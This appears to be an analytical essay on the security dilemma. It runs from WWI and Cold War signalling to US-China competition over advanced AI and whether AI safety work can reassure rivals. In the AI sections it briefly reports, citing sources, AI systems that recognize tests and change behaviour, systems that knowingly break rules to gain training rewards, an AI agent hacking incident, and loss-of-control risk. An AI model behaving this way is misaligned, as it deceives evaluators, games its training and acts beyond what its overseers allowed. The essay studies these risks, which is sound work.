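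In Van Evera's account, allies were harder to restrain because a state that defends itself by attacking cannot easily promise to fight only defensive wars. Britain and France felt unable to hold back Russia, whose defeat they could not risk. Germany discounted British power because it expected to overrun France before Britain could help. A land arms race between 1912 and 1914 also made Germany and Austria think they were becoming more vulnerable, which was part of the reason they tried to present the other powers with a fait accompli in July 1914. Russia and France then mobilized early to avoid being caught unprepared. In Levy's terms, Germany's motive was preventive, because it judged that fighting now was better than fighting later, while Russia and France acted preemptively, in response to an attack that seemed imminent.

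Van Evera also compared the offense-defense balance with the amount of war among the great powers in eight periods, from before 1792 to the 1990s. He found that war followed beliefs about the balance more closely than the real balance. But he made the estimates himself, and his overall scores for the perceived and real balance differ in only one period, 1890 to 1918. The claim that beliefs matter more therefore depends heavily on the First World War.

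Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects most of this account. Drawing on newer historical work, he argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent and expected it to be long and bloody. He denies that they relied on a bold plan for quick victory or attacked because they feared their enemies would move first. If he is right, Germany's neighbors were correct to think it aggressive.

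Van Evera and Lieber partly agree on German aims. Van Evera himself writes of "vast expansionist ambitions" in Germany before 1914, and he thinks states seek wider borders partly because their own seem hard to defend. The open question is whether German leaders would have wanted less if they had understood how strong the defense was. Snyder and Lieber (2008) continued the dispute in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*, and it may never end. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, each consensus in more than a century of debate has proved fragile and short-lived.

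Neither reading gives much support to the spiral model in its strict sense. Lieber portrays Germany as greedy, and in Van Evera's account the most damaging mistake was about how a war would go, not about what rivals wanted. If Van Evera is right about what ministers and generals believed, the case mainly shows that faith in the offensive makes a crisis dangerous whatever the states' motives.

### Was the Cold War a security dilemma?

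Jervis's 2001 article on whether the Cold War was a security dilemma leaves more room for the security dilemma than Gavin's account in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* suggests. Gavin recalls reading the article three or four times and being stunned to realize that its answer was no. When the two first met, he asked whether Jervis believed the security dilemma existed at all, and Jervis responded with questions of his own.

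Jervis thinks Stalin's outlook and behavior are enough to explain why the Cold War began. Stalin pressed for gains in northern Iran and Turkey. In 1950 he authorized North Korea's attack on the South, but only because he was convinced the United States would not resist. He held back mainly where he expected a strong Western response. His 1945 correspondence with Molotov, his foreign minister, shows he believed the Western powers were rivals at best and understood only firmness. He also needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. Nothing short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe seems likely to have made him feel secure.

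Stalin's successors saw better prospects for peace, but they did not accept the status quo either. At Vienna in 1961, Kennedy complained that Khrushchev objected to efforts to remove Communism where it existed but thought it proper to remove free systems elsewhere. Khrushchev replied that Communism would triumph because history was moving that way, and that conflict was inevitable if the United States tried to stop the spread of an idea. A bargain that let both sides keep what they had would have made little sense to him. Soviet leaders would not risk what they held to get more, but in Jervis's judgment they did "want, expect, and seek more".

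American leaders would have been happy to preserve the world as it was after 1945, but they did not think this was possible, so they set out to reduce Soviet power. They also believed that a retreat anywhere would encourage challenges elsewhere, so they saw distant revolutions as threats to the United States. Jervis calls the result a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides in such a dilemma may be willing to give up expansion in return for safety, but shifts in power, events they do not control or their own demanding ideas of safety prevent that bargain. Better diplomacy might help if the two sides merely misunderstood each other, but it cannot resolve a deep security dilemma.

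The spiral model fits some parts of the Cold War better than the whole. The outlines of a European settlement that both sides could tolerate existed by the early 1950s, but the two sides took almost 25 years to formalize it. In the nuclear arms race after the mid-1960s, each side tended to think that the other wanted superiority for political leverage, while both mostly feared falling behind. The Soviet army in Europe was too large and was set up to attack, although Jervis sees no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked invasion after 1950. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States developed more nuclear options in response. Lebow and Stein add that when a Soviet military journal published articles on how the army might fight if war came, Western analysts misused them as evidence that Moscow intended to attack.

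Fear sometimes eased the conflict instead of worsening it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy probably conceded more than he had to, and Khrushchev probably settled for less than he could have got, because both were so frightened of war.

Jervis is persuasive about Stalin, but the broader conclusion depends on how one classifies a state that is both ambitious and afraid. Glaser thought that the spiral and deterrence models both overlooked this type, and the Soviet Union after Stalin seems a good example of it. Jervis says in *Psychology and Security* that he has given different answers to the question over the years, so the 2001 article is not his only view.

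### Soviet signals before Gorbachev

Soviet leaders tried to reassure the United States long before the 1980s, often without success. In May 1956 Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, uses archives to study this cut and eight other Soviet signals of reassurance. He finds that American officials misjudged four of the nine: the 1956 cut, a disarmament proposal of May 1955, the 1955 treaty that ended the occupation of Austria, and the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972.

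American officials misjudged the Soviet troop cut of 1956 but correctly assessed similar cuts in 1960 and 1988, so what the Soviet Union gave up by making the cuts does not explain this pattern well. Bowen argues that the officials looked for signs that Soviet leaders had put their own political position at risk. A leader who acts against the interests of his army or of powerful colleagues, and who has given up some control over politics at home, will suffer personally if the policy fails, whereas a leader who keeps full control can shift the harm onto the population.

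This is a useful refinement of costly signaling because it takes into account who bears the burden of a signal, as well as how large the burden is. But three of the four misjudged signals date from 1955 and 1956, so the Americans may also have judged later signals better because they had better intelligence or more experience of Soviet leaders.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985. His early gestures, such as halting nuclear tests that August, changed few minds in Washington. He then made four larger concessions, which Kydd used as evidence for his model of reassurance.

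In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each country admitted the other's inspectors. Because its terms favored the United States, the treaty was a credible signal by Yoder's test. It was also fairly safe for the Soviet Union, which kept longer-range missiles that could hit the same targets.

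The second concession was the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Gorbachev announced it in February 1988, and the troops left between that May and the following February. A greedy state might also abandon a war it was losing, so the withdrawal was ambiguous. But Jervis thinks Moscow had invaded to keep a client in power, and the withdrawal showed that it would no longer do whatever it took to achieve that.

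By the end of May 1988 President Reagan no longer saw the Soviet Union as an "evil empire". Asked about the phrase in Moscow, he said that he had been talking about another era. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. He promised to withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings, all of which an invasion of Western Europe would have needed. Even so, Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, was harder to convince, and his administration began 1989 with a long policy review. In an American intelligence estimate that April, some analysts thought that Gorbachev mainly wanted a breathing space, while others saw a fundamental change in Soviet aims.

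Events in Eastern Europe did much to convince Bush that Soviet intentions were defensive. Poland got a non-Communist prime minister in August 1989, the Berlin Wall opened in November, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. Gorbachev had given up control of the territory that Stalin had treated as essential to Soviet security. Bush offered to support the Soviet reforms when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December.

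American behavior in these years is a difficult case for the view that a state's reaction to concessions reveals its motives. According to Jervis, historians who blame the United States for the Cold War argue that it answered each of Gorbachev's concessions by demanding more, as a greedy state would. A security-seeking state that still doubted Soviet intentions might have done the same while it waited for better evidence. Jervis concedes that in the final years, with victory in sight, American officials were no longer willing to forgo further gains.

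### Can a concession forced by weakness reassure?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, trace the Soviet retreat to economic decline. They argue that Gorbachev and his advisers' "new thinking" about security, which many scholars had credited for the retreat, was largely a response to that decline. They also argue that changes in the structure of global production gave Moscow another reason to retrench and deal with the West.

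Brooks and Wohlforth also examine Soviet hard-liners, who faced the same economic pressure but resisted the new ideas or had little contact with them. If even the hard-liners came to accept retreat, the ideas mattered less. Brooks and Wohlforth find that the pressure was much heavier than earlier studies assumed, though they accept that material conditions never fully determine a choice.

Soviet weakness alone does not easily explain which concessions Gorbachev made. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, notes that Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO but refused to give Japan the Kuril Islands. Germany was not clearly stronger than Japan, and the islands mattered less to Moscow than East Germany did. Forsberg attributes the difference to trust, which had developed between Soviet and German leaders but not between Soviet and Japanese ones. A defender of the economic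 explanation could reply that East Germany was collapsing and Moscow had no good way to stop it, while nothing comparable was happening in the Kurils.

If decline did force Gorbachev to make concessions, they were weaker evidence of good intentions, but still evidence. Suppose an observer sees a 40 per cent chance that a rival is a security seeker. In a prosperous country, 80 per cent of security seekers and 10 per cent of greedy states would make a certain troop cut. The cut should raise the observer's estimate to 84 per cent. In a country close to bankruptcy, 95 per cent of security seekers and 60 per cent of greedy states would make the same cut, so the estimate should rise only to 51 per cent. But if the rival then makes a concession that 90 per cent of security seekers and 30 per cent of greedy states would make, the estimate reaches 76 per cent.

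A state's concessions are better evidence of defensive intent if poverty did not force it to make them. A greedy state that needed to save money would try to keep the forces most useful for attack, but Gorbachev withdrew tank divisions and river-crossing units from the front line. Such cuts also make the other side safer, whatever their motive. Once the tanks had gone and Eastern Europe had its own governments, a surprise attack on the West was far more difficult, and a hostile successor would have needed years to make it possible again. A rival's weakness is therefore more reason to doubt its future intentions than to doubt the safety its concessions provide in the meantime.

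### What leaders and intelligence services looked at

Leaders and intelligence services have judged rivals' intentions from different evidence. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo studied about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and the Carter and Reagan administrations' views of the Soviet Union. She found that leaders relied on vivid information, such as their impressions from personal meetings, and on evidence that suited their existing theories. They sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services concentrated on the rival's weapons and forces, which they had the staff and methods to count.

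This could explain why Reagan, who had met Gorbachev repeatedly, was reassured before the troop cuts, while many intelligence analysts were not. In the roundtable that Gavin introduced, Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler define Jervis's term "index" as a statement or action that observers believe because it seems inseparable from a state's real capabilities or intentions. A leader may treat a counterpart's manner in private as an index, although a good actor can fake it. Reagan's trust in his impression of Gorbachev turned out well, but Chamberlain trusted his impression of Hitler and was wrong. Counting weapons is safer but slow to detect a change of aims, since a new leader inherits his predecessor's army.

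### Do greedy states cause most wars?

Randall Schweller raised a more basic objection in *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996). He argued that if every state wanted only security, none would have anything to fear, so theories of the security dilemma leave out the greedy states that make others insecure. The obvious example is Nazi Germany, which Jervis notes risked its own survival for a chance to reshape the world. Van Evera reports that Britain hesitated to ally with France and the Soviet Union in the late 1930s partly because it feared that encirclement would make Germany more aggressive. Under the spiral model, such caution is the right response to a frightened state, but in this case it made Hitler's expansion easier.

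Glaser replies in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that states cannot be sure of each other's motives, so even states that seek only security may have reason to arm against each other. The models by Kydd and by Baliga and Sjöström support this argument, but they do not show that such conflicts are common.

Conflicts between states that both sought only security seem to be less common among the great conflicts than the spiral model's early supporters thought. Germany before 1914 and the Soviet Union under Stalin both wanted more than they had, and Jervis doubts that any diplomacy could have ended the Cold War before Soviet aims changed. The model is better at explaining why some of these conflicts became more expensive and dangerous than necessary. Major wars and long rivalries are also a biased sample, because they leave out security seekers who reassured each other early and avoided war.

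## Does competition over advanced AI create a security dilemma?

Advanced AI comes mainly from private companies that build it to sell, unlike the fleets, tank divisions and missiles in the earlier cases, which governments ordered for use against other governments. Other countries may still have reason to fear AI if the state where those companies work could use a lead in it to overpower everyone else.

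Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Those who expect such a lead usually expect it to come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which may come first, would match the most competent people at most of these tasks.

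Supporters of an American race to superintelligence say the United States must build it first, because whoever has it could defeat any state that does not. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument and ask how a rival would respond. If an American project could overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China would have to treat the project as a threat to its existence, even if the Americans only wanted to be safe. On these assumptions, competition over AI is a severe security dilemma.

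The assumptions are demanding because the leap in military power would have to be both sudden and able to defeat nuclear deterrence. A gradual lead would give others time to catch up or interfere. If both conditions held, China might attack American data centers before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. It might instead steal the results, which would leave the United States with no lead, but it would have more reason to attack if its spying failed.

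Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. It might not know how close the Americans were to building it, but a project that needs enormous data centers is hard to hide. Or it might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could slow down for safety without risking defeat.

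Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each enter a war expecting to win. They have doubts about whether a preventive attack is likely, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

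### A danger both sides share

A state that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, a risk that did not arise with weapons such as battleships. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but they argue that the conditions that would make racing worthwhile also increase the danger. A system able to defeat every army would be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and the sudden leap that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to learn how to control it. A race would also draw money and people away from research on control.

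Since both sides would suffer, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if neither side races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their table prints each pair of payoffs in the reverse of the order their text requires.) Holding back is then the better choice if the rival has more than a 1/9 chance, or about 11 per cent, of doing the same. They infer that checks on a rival could make cooperation possible even if they were far from perfect.

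That threshold is low because being left behind (0) is scored as only slightly worse than a race (1). Elsewhere, the paper treats being left behind as a catastrophe. In an example there, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it was at least 90 per cent sure that China would not build. If it saw a 40 per cent chance of losing control, it would need to be only 60 per cent sure.

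The shared danger therefore encourages restraint only to the extent that governments believe in it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. A government that put the risk at 1 per cent would hold back only if it were 99 per cent sure that its rival would too, so it would almost certainly build. A more cautious rival that expected this would have little reason to wait. One government that is optimistic about the risk might be enough to push others into building, much as Baliga and Sjöström showed that a few greedy states can frighten everyone into arming.

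Finally, Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country, so an American victory might not protect American democracy. This gives citizens a reason to prefer restraint, but leaders who expect to hold the power may not see it as a drawback.

### Where AI falls among Jervis's worlds

Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attack has the advantage and offensive forces look like defensive ones. Anyone who expects AI to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage already assumes that attack has the advantage, because no defense would work against the leader. Without that assumption, it is uncertain whether AI will favor attack or defense. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI will favor attackers, for instance by helping them design biological weapons or find submarines and mobile missile launchers. In a chapter of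 Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), however, James Fearon suggests that starting a war becomes somewhat riskier if both sides can break into each other's military systems, because neither can be sure that a complex operation will work.

Jervis was concerned with telling attack from defense, but AI also has many peaceful uses, so a rival first has to tell military uses from civilian ones. Katzke and Futerman apply a framework that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed for dual-use technology, which serves both peaceful and military ends. The framework classifies a technology by how easily an observer can tell the two kinds of use apart and how deeply it is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more of a country's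 other secrets when the technology is everywhere.

| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: the superpowers agreed on limits without sending inspectors | Warships between the world wars: governments could check the limits through their own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: states accepted close inspection because it exposed little else | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s on: the superpowers' talks repeatedly failed |

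The talks about satellites are the closest parallel to AI. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet inspectors could have looked for the difference only by getting close to American space systems, which American officials feared would expose other military secrets.

Katzke and Futerman put AI in general in the same category, but they think superintelligence is different because building it would need the very largest data centers and no economy can depend on it until it exists. This seems too hopeful, since the models that companies sell now are also steps toward more powerful ones, and engineers already use AI coding agents to build the agents' successors. A rival can see a large data center from above, but Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, doubts that visible signs alone will show whether its computing power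 serves civilian or military purposes. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

### The same skill repairs and attacks

Repairing a software flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first, so an AI model that helps defenders search for flaws can also help attackers.

Rendall and colleagues note that AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a powerful tool for breaching it, and that an enemy could use it to threaten military command and control. The same model might do both, so a foreign government that learned of it could not tell from the model alone whether its owner intended to use it for defense or attack. Testing the model might not settle the question either. Rendall and colleagues write that the most advanced systems can often recognize a test and sometimes change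 their behavior when they do.

Fearon considers a state whose AI could find every enemy foothold in its own networks and disable the enemy's command and communications. Together, these defensive and offensive abilities could make the state's conventional forces much more effective, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could do it without the enemy finding out beforehand.

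An AI system might also attack without its owner intending it. Rendall and colleagues report that some systems already knowingly break rules to pursue the rewards that developers use to train them. Their evidence includes 2026 reports by OpenAI and by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, on a hacking incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cite a security incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

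If an American system broke into a Chinese ministry in this way, Beijing would have to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an American operation. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example, Athens could at least have questioned its overaggressive commander and told Sparta what had happened. An AI company might first have to find out that its own system was responsible.

This does not prove that such models favor attackers, since defenders can use them to repair flaws before anyone exploits them. But even using them only for repairs could worry a rival, because a state that had secured its own networks would have less to fear from a retaliatory cyberattack, much as a missile shield reduces its owner's fear of nuclear retaliation.

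### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Fearon doubts that AI will give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. With nuclear weapons, a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. That is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion, even though its economy is tiny compared with the US economy. By the same reasoning, a country that became very rich through AI still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

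AI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed the enemy's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon finds both unlikely. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at the same time, with no chance to rehearse. A state that feared such a strike could add decoys and further isolate its command systems from outside networks. A state could get around a missile shield by sending nuclear weapons underwater or smuggling them into the enemy's country.

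This is a strong argument against the idea that the winner of an AI race would rule the world, but it is not very reassuring. A nuclear bomb hidden in a foreign city may be meant only to deter an attack, but it would still terrify the country that found it. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could be dangerous as well as costly, and that fear of a first strike could matter in a crisis. If he is right, AI could revive the nuclear security dilemma without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

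He also allows for smaller gains, such as better targeting of conventional missiles, which might help a state seize territory. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also don't reduce the danger of losing control of AI, and he says he has no considered view on threats from AI systems that act on their own.

Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) sees more danger to deterrence than Fearon does. An article from the Institute for Law & AI points out that if deterrence holds, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it fails, the threat to international security is grave whoever wins. That gives both sides a good reason to stop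 racing, but it does little to reassure a government that expects the other to continue.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, although the argument so far depends on the possibility of such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

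Paul Triolo makes a similar case in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review. He says the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, have few or no military links, and work on products for consumers and businesses. In his account, American experts first wanted to restrict computing power to prevent the misuse of AI in general, then shifted their focus to China in 2021 and 2022. Rendall and his co-authors add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which they compare to earlier groups that had a stake in competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats.

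American leaders talk openly about a race. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting powerful chips to China, which a government fully committed to a race would be unlikely to do.

The evidence that China is not racing has gaps too. Its government aims to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, although a state can want to lead in AI without racing to superintelligence. In a footnote, Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report whose headline described China as "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". A lack of public statements is also weak evidence, because a government that was racing might hide it. The civilian character of Chinese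 companies is weak evidence too, because civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart. China is probably competing hard in AI without having made superintelligence a national goal, but evidence from 2025 can't settle what it is doing now.

### How a belief in a race can start one

China's view could change quickly if its leaders accepted the American account of the stakes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premise that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. A Chinese government that believed this would find it hard to ignore an American project, even if it had shown little interest in superintelligence before.

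Something like a spiral may already have begun. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and later tightened the controls. China retaliated with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, while Huawei worked to build a Chinese supply chain for AI chips. An American official who already believed the two countries were in an AI race could take Huawei's effort as proof. Triolo calls the race a "self-fulfilling prophecy". He worries that each government may eventually concentrate computing power in one or two favored companies. Competition among about a dozen firms in each country would then become a contest between states.

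By Kydd's reasoning about build-ups, Huawei's effort should barely change American opinions of China's intentions. China would try to make chips it could no longer buy whether it was frightened, ambitious or only wanted a healthy computer industry. But better reasoning in Washington might not be enough. A Chinese leader with no interest in superintelligence still has reason to start a project if he expects the Americans to act on the mistaken belief that he wants it.

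### How well the model fits

Some conditions of the security dilemma clearly hold for AI. No higher authority can enforce a promise about AI between the United States and China. Neither government can be sure of the other's aims or easily tell which of the other's models and data centers would support an attack.

The model assumes that states arm out of fear or greed, which fits AI less well. Companies build AI for profit, so a new data center is weaker evidence of hostile intent than a new tank division. Restraint would also mean giving up more than it does with tanks, because AI is a source of new medicines and better software. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on all AI would be infeasible, so they would limit only projects to build the most advanced general-purpose systems, which would also let countries keep more of these benefits. AI also differs because a state could lose control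 of its own project and be in danger even if its rival did nothing.

Nobody knows whether superintelligence would arrive suddenly, whether it could defeat nuclear deterrence, or whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. It is also unclear how seriously each government takes the risk of losing control of AI.

It is unclear whether both governments are security seekers. Katzke and Futerman assume they are, but note that American advocates of a race have openly called for military superiority. According to Rendall and colleagues, the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance". Officials may mean mainly commercial success, or a lead that would keep the country safe, but even an unbiased Chinese official could take the phrase literally.

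## Can a rival read AI safety work as non-threatening?

A nuclear-armed state can fit its warheads with permissive action links, locks that prevent detonation unless someone enters a secret code. Patell and Guest note that these locks constrain individuals rather than the military as a whole. They stop a rogue officer from starting a war, but not the government, which has the codes. A rival that learns about the locks can tell that the government fears an unauthorized launch, but learns almost nothing about whether the government would order a launch itself.

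AI safety work, meaning research and practice intended to keep AI systems under control and prevent accidents and misuse, raises the same problem. A state that does this work may want its rival to conclude that it fears losing control of its systems and that it will not use them against the rival. The rival can believe that the state fears losing control and still doubt that it will refrain from using the systems against it.

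Suppose a rival considers 100 possible governments that might be running an AI program. Sixty want only security and 40 are greedy, and half of each group fear losing control of their AI systems. If only the fearful governments fund serious safety work, a rival that sees such work can narrow the possibilities to 30 that want only security and 20 that are greedy. The rival can now be certain that the government fears losing control, but the chance that the government is greedy is still 40 per cent.

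Safety work would be more reassuring if greedy governments were more reckless. If only ten of the 40 greedy governments feared losing control, the chance that a government doing this work is greedy would fall to 25 per cent. A government in a hurry to dominate may well dismiss warnings that would delay it. But it has a strong reason to heed them, because a system it can't control is no use for conquest.

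### Would a state bent on dominance do the same work?

Much safety work fails as a costly signal because a greedy state would do it just as readily. Patell and Guest discuss the work of making models follow their specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Developers and governments want this anyway, so assigning researchers to it may signal little unless the government also publicly declares that it intends restraint. Even then, the signal depends on how much of the work would have happened by default. If a company needs 200 researchers to make its product reliable and employs 220, only the extra 20 could be evidence of restraint.

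Even those 20 are weak evidence. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state on its way to a decisive strategic advantage has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack. It will therefore accept any cost that does not depend on what it does later, and then use its advantage. A safety budget is a cost of this kind, and an even worse signal than burning money, because the aggressive state gets a more obedient system in return.

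A developer could instead try to show that its models would refuse to help attack another country. According to Patell and Guest, the rival would have to believe that the models it knows about lack either the ability or the tendency to help, and that no others exist. Developers have reasons to keep their methods secret, which makes the known models hard to check. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse, so a rival would need to know that nobody had altered the model since it was tested. To rule out hidden models, the rival might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the developer's country.

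### What the rival can observe

Some kinds of safety work are easier to observe than others, and some would appeal less to a state bent on dominance. The answers in the last column assume that this state is competent and wants to keep control of its own systems.

| Safety work | What can a rival observe? | Does it also raise capability? | Would a greedy state do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | Published methods and the behavior of public models | Often, because obedient models are more useful | Yes, it needs systems that obey |
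| Interpretability (studying how models work inside) | Published research, but little about secret models | Possibly, if it helps developers fix faults | Yes, to detect disobedience |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Published results, but often not the full methods | Not directly, though some testing techniques do | Yes, to learn what its systems can do |
| Protection of model weights | Very little, because the details have to stay secret | No, but it helps preserve a lead | Yes, perhaps more eagerly than a security seeker |
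| Incident reporting | Whatever the developer or government discloses | Very little | Yes in private, less readily in public |
| Pauses in training | The announcement and perhaps activity at data centers, but not what the chips are computing | No, though other research may continue | A short pause, yes; a long one while rivals advance, much less readily |

Alignment training is hard to separate from making a better product. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also improves performance. It trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Interpretability is less obviously useful for building stronger models, but a greedy government would still want to know whether its system was hiding something.

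Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Testers have to draw out the model's best performance, and the techniques they use can also improve models in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues mention the instruction to "think step by step", which testers found valuable and some developers have since built into their systems. A good test also lets anyone trying to build a dangerous capability measure their progress. Even honest results may be hard for a rival to interpret, because current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, according to Rendall and colleagues.

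Of all AI safety work, a rival has the most reason to dislike the protection of model weights. Katzke and Futerman warned that if China could no longer steal the results of an American superintelligence project, it would have more reason to attack. But this protection also keeps the weights away from criminals and terrorists, whom both governments fear.

Incident reports could help a rival tell an accident from an attack. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese ministry without orders, a prompt and detailed report would support the American claim that nobody had intended it. A greedy state would be more reluctant to publish such reports because they expose weaknesses in its systems, though it might invent an accident to cover up an attack. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that never become public.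 Rivals would need to agree on what counts as an incident and who must report it to whom.

A pause in training comes closest to showing a rival that a state is a security seeker. Suppose the rival thinks the chance of this is even, and that 95 per cent of security seekers and 90 per cent of greedy states would do alignment training. Seeing alignment training should raise the rival's estimate only to 51 per cent. If 40 per cent of security seekers but only 10 per cent of greedy states would stop training for a year while others caught up, a verified pause should raise it to 80 per cent. A pause is much weaker evidence if the state stopped because its model had become uncontrollable, since a greedy state would probably stop then too.

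### When safer technology makes states race harder

Even sincere safety work may give a rival reason to worry. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which making a dangerous technology safer can increase the chance of disaster. As each use becomes less dangerous, states become more willing to use the technology before they understand it well, a mechanism the paper calls risk compensation.

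In the model, two states compete to be first to gain a strategic advantage from a new technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each period. In every period, each state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or (at a higher level) use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the third level can win without risk. Before that, any use may cause a disaster that harms both states. If both use the technology, the state with the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster.

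A disaster is worth −1 to each state, winning is worth 0, and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between them. Enmity is always below 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level two and the laggard is at level one. Each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up after each period. A state that uses a version one level below the most powerful it knows how to build runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster. That weaker version has no effect in half of attempts, compared with 5 per cent for the most powerful version. Stafford and colleagues find that behavior changes when the risk from using the most powerful version passes about 17 per cent, and again when it passes about 20 per cent. The last column below follows from their rules and settings.

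| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker, safer version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the safer version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both use their most powerful version | 9% |
| 15% | Both use their most powerful version from the start | 16% |
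| 10% | Both use their most powerful version from the start | 11% |

Cutting the risk of each use from 25 to 15 per cent makes a disaster about four times as likely. A further cut to 10 per cent reduces that likelihood, but a disaster is still nearly three times as likely as it was at 25 per cent. The cut from 25 to 15 per cent also lowers both states' expected payoffs, the leader's from −0.10 to −0.17 and the laggard's from −0.27 to −0.41.

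The players in this model read each other correctly. The laggard knows exactly how much the leader wants to win and has no reason to doubt that the safety work is sincere. It loses because the leader no longer has a good reason to wait.

But this result holds only if the weaker version is fairly safe and moderately effective, so that states have an alternative to the powerful one. The calculation also assumes that states settle on the safest stable pattern of behavior open to them, which real rivals may not manage. If they are already using their most powerful versions at a risk of 25 per cent, because each expects the other to, a safety improvement simply makes the race safer.

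Safety improvements are also more likely to help when enmity is high, because the states are more likely to be using their most powerful technology already. People who expect the winner of an AI race to dominate everyone else think that losing would be almost as bad as a disaster, which puts enmity close to 1. The paradox is therefore less likely to hold in the race they fear most than in a milder rivalry, where governments are still showing some restraint that they could abandon. Reducing enmity, by contrast, never makes the race more dangerous in the model.

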